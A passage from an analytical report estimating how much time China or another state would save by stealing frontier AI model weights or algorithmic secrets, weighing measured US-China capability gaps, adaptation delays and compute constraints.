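| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | December 2026 to March 2027, a forecast (scaling01) | 8.6 to 11 | 5.6 to 8 months |

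The possible time saving fell by about half after GPT-4 but does not seem to have fallen since. Even for GPT-4 it was less than a year, so a thief in China would not have saved "years" by stealing any of these models. The rows use two different indexes, so differences of a month or two between rows mean little.

### Why measurements of the gap disagree

The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put it three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model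 for cyber tasks. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

CAISI's is the best of these as a measure of general ability. It chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and they cover programming, cybersecurity, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Its statistical method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both:

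| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Three mathematics competitions (public) | 96 to 97% | 96 to 100% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would conclude that stealing GPT-5.5 was pointless. The mathematics problems may be too easy to separate the two models, since both get nearly all of them right. DeepSeek may also have trained its model with the public tests in mind.

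#### Narrow and broad indexes

For Kimi-K3, scaling01 calculated a gap of about 1.5 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, less than a third of the gap on Epoch's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short programming problems, and scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability. Kimi-K3 did well at programming but still trailed a version of GPT-5.2 that was seven months older on a test of advanced mathematics.

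If trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. The shorter gap may be the right one to use for a state that wants help with ordinary programming, in which case theft would save it no time. For a state that wants the best available model for research or hacking, a broader or specialised index is a better measure.

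Some sources give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These figures can't go into the formula without an estimate of how fast Chinese models are improving. At 1% a month, China would need six months to make up 6%, but at 3% a month only two. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test, even if the weaker one is just as many months behind.

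#### Gaps in ability and gaps in time

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), includes a chart titled "A Widening Cyber Gap", but a month later AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Remler's chart shows the share of tasks that each country's best model had solved on one cybersecurity benchmark, while AISI measured how many months Chinese models were behind. If American models start improving faster, they can pull further ahead in tasks solved while Chinese models remain the same number of months behind. Remler's data also stop in early April, before DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out, and lack scores for several Chinese models that were already available.

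The same distinction probably explains why The Decoder described CAISI's results as showing a widening gap, although CAISI wrote that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months.

A growing difference in ability still matters for theft, because it lengthens the forward-looking gap unless Chinese models also start improving faster. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16 for Z AI's and 14 for Moonshot's. This difference in rates is the main reason scaling01's forward-looking gaps are so much longer than its backward-looking ones.

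#### Released and unreleased models

Nearly all these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. In July, scaling01 suspected that Kimi-K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were holding back their best models, and that more thorough American safety testing could hide another month of the lead. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models. This fits scaling01's suspicion, since some of those models may have existed inside the companies when Kimi-K3 came out.

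China may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese developers could well "have things privately that are really, really good". If so, the true gap is shorter than the published one, and theft would save less time. Axios also reported that China had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected, so even people with access to secret information had misjudged it.

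Remler thinks the gap gets too much attention. In his view, the United States should ask what Chinese models can do, because one that could run a whole cyberattack unaided would be dangerous even if American models were better. This is a good argument about misuse, and it means that an estimate of time saved doesn't fully measure how much a theft matters. A theft that saves China five months matters much more if it gives China its first model capable of such an attack than if China already has one.

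### The claims about theft beside the gap at the time

The table compares the main claims about theft with the gap each author had in mind and with measurements from around the same date.

| Date | Claim about theft | Gap the claim relies on | Gap measured around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: GPT-4's weights do little for China, but those of an automated AI researcher would erase the lead | A future lead of one to two years | 14 months in May 2024 (Epoch AI) |
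| August 2024 | Nevo: theft might give an attacker "years of advantage" | None stated, and no rival named | No more than 14 months for China (Epoch AI) |
| Early 2025 | Covino and Delaney: stealing unreleased models could bring China long-term parity | 7 to 10 months | 3 to 6 months in May 2025 (Recorded Future) |
| April 2025 | AI 2027: theft cuts China's lag to about two months, an implied saving of about four | About six months in mid-2026 | 3 to 6 months in May 2025 (Recorded Future) |
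| – | Banerjee: theft is worth little if open-weight models are almost as good | A couple of months between open and closed models | 3 months (Epoch AI), later 4 (Epoch AI) |

Epoch calculated its figures for 2024 afterwards, so Aschenbrenner and Nevo could not have used them.

The gap can't explain why Aschenbrenner and Nevo disagreed, since they spoke only two months apart. Epoch's dates support Aschenbrenner's June 2024 remark about GPT-4, though for a reason he didn't give. A Chinese model had passed GPT-4 in May 2024, so stealing GPT-4 would no longer have saved any time.

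AI 2027's estimate and Banerjee's argument depend much more on the gap. A different starting gap would directly change AI 2027's four-month saving, and Banerjee's conclusion would not hold if the best open-weight models were a year or more behind.

Covino and Delaney make a new argument, that the models most worth stealing are ones outsiders can't use, so their claim would hold even if the gap between released models closed completely. Aschenbrenner's main claim also depends less on the gap than on whether a stolen model can do research by itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore more relevant to that claim than any comparison of Chinese and American benchmark scores.

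None of these analysts seems to have publicly lowered an estimate of how much time theft would save because the gap had narrowed. The AI 2027 team came closest when it reviewed its six-month gap in August 2026, but it kept the figure. Only AISI's and Epoch's measurements of the gap have changed, and those are not estimates of what theft would save.

### Whether the gap could widen again

In July 2026 the gap looked likely to close. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, until Kimi-K3 appeared, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month gap. By late November, coverage had turned to the difficulties facing Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new US Commerce Department rule and a simultaneous effort by American AI companies to stop practices that Chinese developers have long relied on. The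 News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rules restrict access to data centres outside China and that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. It says these measures are delaying major Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

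A slowdown like Moonshot's would make theft much more valuable. Suppose a Chinese developer would need nine months to match a new American model, and its releases then start coming half as often, with no larger improvement in each. It would then need about 18 months. If theft involves a three-month delay, it would save six months before the slowdown and 15 after it. This assumes the slowdown doesn't lengthen the thief's delay, which could grow if the loss of overseas computing also made the stolen model harder to run.

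Chinese developers were already short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Remler quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, as saying in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". A few months later Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which helped narrow the gap on AISI's cyber tests and Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. So a shortage of compute doesn't reliably predict that China will fall further behind over the next few months.

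Distillation could also limit the effect of the new rules. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using it more widely, which could undercut American chip controls. Much depends on whether American companies' new defences against distillation work. It is too early to tell, because most Chinese models released in 2026 predate them.

#### Anthropic's claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible

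The most ambitious forecast of a wider gap comes from Anthropic, an American developer. Its *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in the ability of their best models by 2028. It described American models at the time as at least several months ahead.

Anthropic made this conditional on government action against two ways Chinese developers keep up. The first is access to advanced American chips, through smuggling and rented data centres abroad. Anthropic pointed to federal charges accusing a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which export law did not then prevent. The second is distillation. Anthropic wanted the government to declare it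 illegal and to help American companies share information about it. It also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. If governments did not act, Anthropic expected Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028.

Anthropic presents the 12-to-24-month lead as part of a scenario and does not show how it calculated the figure. The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Chinese developers would find it hard to replace the American chips they lost. The case for the second is weaker, because Toner and Beren both doubt that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers stay close.

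Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. Chinese developers compete with it, often at much lower prices, and have trained their models on its outputs. Restrictions on their chips and on distillation would protect both its business and any national lead. This interest is a reason for particular caution about its view of how much distillation helps Chinese developers, even though it can see the fraudulent accounts, which outsiders can't.

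In Anthropic's scenario, China doesn't match the major American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This is a forward-looking gap, so it should be compared with scaling01's 8.6 to 11 months for Mythos Preview rather than with a published gap of four or five months. A lead of 12 months would be only slightly longer than scaling01's figures, but a lead of 24 months would be a much larger change. The November measures partly meet both of Anthropic's conditions, so the next few Chinese models should give some evidence of whether the forecast was right.

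Anthropic doesn't discuss the theft of weights in the essay, but its plan would make them a more attractive target. If China would otherwise wait 12 to 24 months for a comparable model, and needed three months to make use of stolen weights, the theft would save it 9 to 21 months. Anthropic's range matches the lead of one to two years that Aschenbrenner thought the United States could have if it kept its secrets. Controls on chips and distillation might produce such a lead, but China could still remove most of it, at least for the stolen model, by stealing the weights.

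## What a thief needs besides the weights

Analysts' estimates of the time saved also differ because they consider different thefts. Banerjee mainly considers theft of the weights alone. In AI 2027, Chinese spies keep up with OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and occasionally steal its code, for years before they take the weights. Aschenbrenner discusses leaks of secrets and weights together. A state with only the weights can run the stolen model, but it needs the secrets to build the next one as the leader would. It also needs chips to make much use of the weights or the secrets.

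### What algorithmic secrets are worth

The strongest recent claim that theft would save years comes from RAND's 2026 report, which warns about stolen algorithmic secrets rather than weights. A stolen training method gives a state what RAND calls a "generative advantage", because the state can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its developers published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made all their later models more useful.

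RAND did not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight, so its estimate of "years" is a judgement. The report cites a halving of compute requirements every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means that methods became almost three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival that received three years of improvements at once could train an equivalent model with about a twentieth of the compute. But the rate covers all improvements, whether published or secret. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that developers had published everything until a couple of years earlier, so for most of that period a rival could read about new methods without stealing them.

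A secret also loses its value once the rival discovers it independently or someone publishes it. RAND calls the time until then the secret's shelf life and thinks it can range from weeks to years. Shelf life limits the time saved by stealing secrets, just as *g*, the month in which the rival would match the model unaided, limits the time saved by stealing weights.

RAND notes that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into the model, but doesn't say which. The architecture is the most obvious candidate. A thief would learn much less about how the developer filtered its data, set up its reinforcement learning or decided which experiments to run, which is what the thief would most need to know to train a successor.

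Secrets are easier to steal than weights. Dean says that taking a kilobyte of important text each month needs about a million times less bandwidth than taking two terabytes of weights, though those figures imply about two billion times less. Around 1,000 employees of a leading developer could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. A rival's progress before it takes the weights probably already reflects stolen secrets, as in AI 2027, so an estimate that includes the value of those secrets in the gain from stealing the weights counts them twice.

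### Aschenbrenner's figure in years

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets American developers would discover on the way to human-level AI could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute, if the developers could protect them. He put the usual rate of algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about two years and a hundredfold gain about four.

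Aschenbrenner doesn't make this conversion himself, but it fits his expectation that American developers would be "years ahead" by default. The conversion estimates how long a rival would need to discover equally good methods. It probably overstates how much sooner the rival would have a given capability, because without the theft the rival would also have been adding chips. RAND reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. The table shows how much sooner a rival would reach a given level of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) if it stole the secrets, assuming its own methods would otherwise improve at Aschenbrenner's rate.

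| Growth in the rival's compute | Secrets worth 10 times more compute | Secrets worth 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 48 months |
| Twofold a year | 15 months | 30 months |
| Fivefold a year | 10 months | 20 months |

The last row is close to the 10 to 23 months inferred earlier from Aschenbrenner's remarks about the American lead. The first row describes a country that can't get any more chips. So the same secrets save more time for a rival under strict export controls, provided it has enough compute to use them.

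#### Whether the secrets have stayed secret

These savings hold only if rivals would not have got the secrets anyway. Aschenbrenner thought they might not, because the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances. He expected much larger gaps between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models.

So far, secrecy has not stopped Chinese developers from narrowing the gap with American ones. Epoch AI put the gap at 14 months in May 2024, just before Aschenbrenner wrote, and most estimates from 2026 are between four and eight months. Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival and that people take secrets with them when they change jobs. Researchers can also often work out how to do something once they know it is possible. Epoch AI points out that several developers produced reasoning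 models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less training compute. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted this. He forecast a long lead only if security improved. Otherwise, he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which may have happened. The NSA, CISA and FBI also think that Chinese developers have been extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says that it makes development "significantly shorter",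 without saying by how many months. This is a stronger claim than Toner's view that distillation helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese models are so close. But DeepSeek has published important methods of its own, so leaks and copying can't be the whole explanation.

The estimate of time saved doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. If Chinese developers have been getting equivalent methods within months, by whatever route, then stealing those methods would have saved them months, not two to four years. That could change if American companies become much better at keeping secrets.

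#### How much of the lead comes from secrets

A factor of 10 to 100 also looks high for the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with its training compute, release date and developer. They credited a company's own "secret sauce" if its models consistently scored higher than their compute and release date would predict.

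They found that such advantages are real. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, which is within Aschenbrenner's range. At the frontier, though, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

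This is good evidence that a rival can't reach the frontier on stolen methods alone, but weaker evidence about what the secrets are worth now. The study's data end in March 2025, and a company's advantage includes its own data and its engineers' skill as well as its secrets. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so a thief would have to steal the right recipe.

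Secrets may also be less useful to a thief with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more data for the same amount of compute. The benefit of both grows with compute, so a method that cuts the compute a leading developer needs by a factor of 10 might save a much smaller one considerably less. This result relies on extrapolation and is sensitive to how the benefit of the older networks changes with scale.

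### How long it takes to get a stolen model running

The earlier examples allowed one month for adaptation. There is very little evidence for that or any other figure.

A thief must first work out the architecture. A weights file usually lists the size of each block of numbers, and often its name, so an engineer can reconstruct much of the model's structure. The file may omit some details, such as the activation functions, the simple formulas that the model applies between layers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said a thief can't always infer the exact architecture from the weights, but counted this among the minor obstacles.

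The thief needs software that divides the model among many chips and keeps them all busy. If the model works as an agent, the thief also needs a harness, the program that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* suggests that Anthropic's harness for Mythos very likely includes innovations of its own. A thief that didn't steal the harness would have to write one, and the model might perform worse with it. The thief also needs suitable chips and engineers who can make these parts work together.

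The widest range of guesses comes from a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*. One participant thought that reconstructing a model from only a list of named blocks could take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. The participant recalled that getting Google's Gemma to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. Others expected less difficulty. One suggested trying the standard activation functions until the model worked well, and another thought that a thief who could steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code too.

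The low end of that range is a few weeks' work for a large team. At the high end, the thief would do better to build its own model. Neither figure was calculated, and the high one seems unlikely for a state that has spied on the developer for years.

#### The delay to DeepSeek V4

Chips may cause a longer delay than architecture. American developers mostly write their software for chips that China can't freely buy, so a Chinese thief might have to rewrite it for Huawei's. DeepSeek had to adapt its own software to Huawei's chips for V4, its April 2026 model. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said this took months, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* reports a market view that it delayed the release by almost three months.

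Neither account is firm evidence. The state has an interest in presenting the delay as a patriotic choice, and according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a failed training run probably delayed the model by months. DeepSeek was also adapting its own model, which it understood completely. A thief would know less about the model, but might accept software that ran it inefficiently.

Later thefts may be easier to exploit. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that chips from several Chinese makers could run DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, whereas chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei declared a whole line of its products "fully adapted" to V4 within hours. Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek beforehand, which it couldn't do with the victim of a theft. Still, Chinese engineers now have more practice adapting models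 to Chinese chips, and a thief with enough smuggled or rented Nvidia chips could avoid that work.

| Estimate of the delay | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Huawei's chips running DeepSeek V4 after its release | Company statement, after joint preparation |
| A month or so | DeepCent getting Agent-2 to run efficiently on mixed chips | AI Futures Project's judgement for a scenario |
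| Almost three months | DeepSeek reworking V4 for Huawei's chips | Market view reported by AI Proem |
| Many person-months to millions of person-years | Reconstructing a model from the bare weights | Forum guess |

One to three months is a reasonable estimate of how long China would need to adapt a stolen model, because it has experienced engineers and probably some of the code. The difference between one month and three matters at China's present distance from the frontier. If China would match a model on its own after 8.6 months but steals it at month 2, it saves 5.6 months if adaptation takes one month and 3.6 months if it takes three. A state without such engineers would probably take longer, but if it is years from building a model itself, a few extra months would reduce the saving only slightly.

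### Why equal models do not mean equal power

A state that gets a stolen model running still has to decide how many copies it can afford to run. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and compute, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that this number matters more than whose model is slightly better. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees. A country can employ only as many of them as its chips can run, so the United States, with roughly 10 times China's compute, could put about 10 times as many to work on tasks such as designing drugs or doing AI research. (A chart in the same article gives the two countries 77% and 12% of the world total, which is a ratio of just over six.)

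This also explains how China can be close behind in models despite having much less compute. Heim likens chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many or try out as many new designs.

Heim was not writing about theft. He expected China to match American models in 2025 without it, though Chinese models were still about eight months behind that December on Epoch AI's index. His argument still applies directly to a stolen model, because the thief would have the same model but fewer chips to run it on. If China doubled its compute every year, it would take about 2.7 to 3.3 years to run as many copies as the United States could on the day of the theft. Theft might therefore let China run its first copy six months sooner without shortening the wait for enough chips to match that number.

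The shortage of compute matters most for activities that can absorb almost any number of workers. AI research is one, and it also needs compute for experiments. Epoch AI reasons that if a new method helps two companies equally, a tenfold gap in compute between them remains a tenfold gap. A thief with all the leader's methods would likewise still be held back by having less compute. AI 2027 similarly assumes that DeepCent, with half of OpenBrain's compute, advances half as fast. Selling access to the model is another. Banerjee thinks a state like Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips.

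#### Uses that need few chips

Other uses need far less compute. In the same Interconnects article, from April 2026, Nathan Lambert estimated that serving a model the size of Mythos might take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day. He stressed that this was a rough guess and that the model might run slowly. At that rate, the cost would be $3.7 million a year, which is a barrier to amateurs but not to a state. North Korea reportedly spends so much on cyber operations that this would be about 1% or less of the total, and China could afford thousands of such installations. Heim estimated that China gained computing power equivalent to about a million H100s from a single failure of export controls, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips for Huawei through a front company.

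A small installation could be enough for a serious cyberattack. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who made 10 would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders of a real network might notice the failures, but the attacker could move on to another target. Someone who wants a model's help designing a biological weapon may need only one copy.

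The number of copies a country can run still matters in a longer cyber conflict. In AI 2027, American officials value Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond. If both countries have the same model, the one with more chips can search more software and use what it finds to repair its own systems. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much of a country's software a thief can attack at once, though it does little to protect any single target.

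### One theft under three assumptions

Suppose a rival usually matches each of the leader's models nine months late. The leader has a new model at month 0 and its successor at month 4, so without a theft the rival would match them at months 9 and 13. Now suppose the rival steals the first model at month 2.

In the first case, the rival gets only the weights and has to write its own serving software, which takes three months. It then continues to develop models with its own methods, and the stolen model makes its research 1.3 times as fast as it was with the AI it already had. This is the figure used earlier for China in 2026.

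In the second case, the rival also steals the secrets and the code, so adaptation takes one month. The rival has as much compute as the leader and advances at the leader's pace from month 3.

In the third case, the thief steals the same things but has much less compute. From month 3 it advances at half the leader's pace, which is slower than before the theft. When it was nine months behind, it could copy published methods and distill models the leader had already released. Now that it is only three months behind, it has less to copy and must do more of the research itself, which takes compute.

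| | Weights alone | Weights, secrets and code, with ample compute | Weights, secrets and code, with scarce compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model works | Month 5 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Time saved on the stolen model | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Rival matches the successor | About month 12 | Month 7 | Month 11 |
| Time saved on the successor | About 1 month | 6 months | 2 months |
| Lag behind the leader on the successor | About 8 months | 3 months | 7 months |

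These figures all follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why two analysts can agree about the gap between countries and disagree about how much time a theft would save. In every case, the rival matches the stolen model four to six months sooner. It matches the successor one to six months sooner, and secrets add much more to that saving when the rival has the chips to use them.

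The third rival is the most like China. It also gets less out of its six months with the stolen model than the second rival does, because it can run fewer copies, although the difference might be small for a single cyberattack. The theft soon stops saving it time on later models. If the successor came at month 6 instead of month 4, the third rival, working at half pace, would match it at month 15, the same month as if it had stolen nothing.
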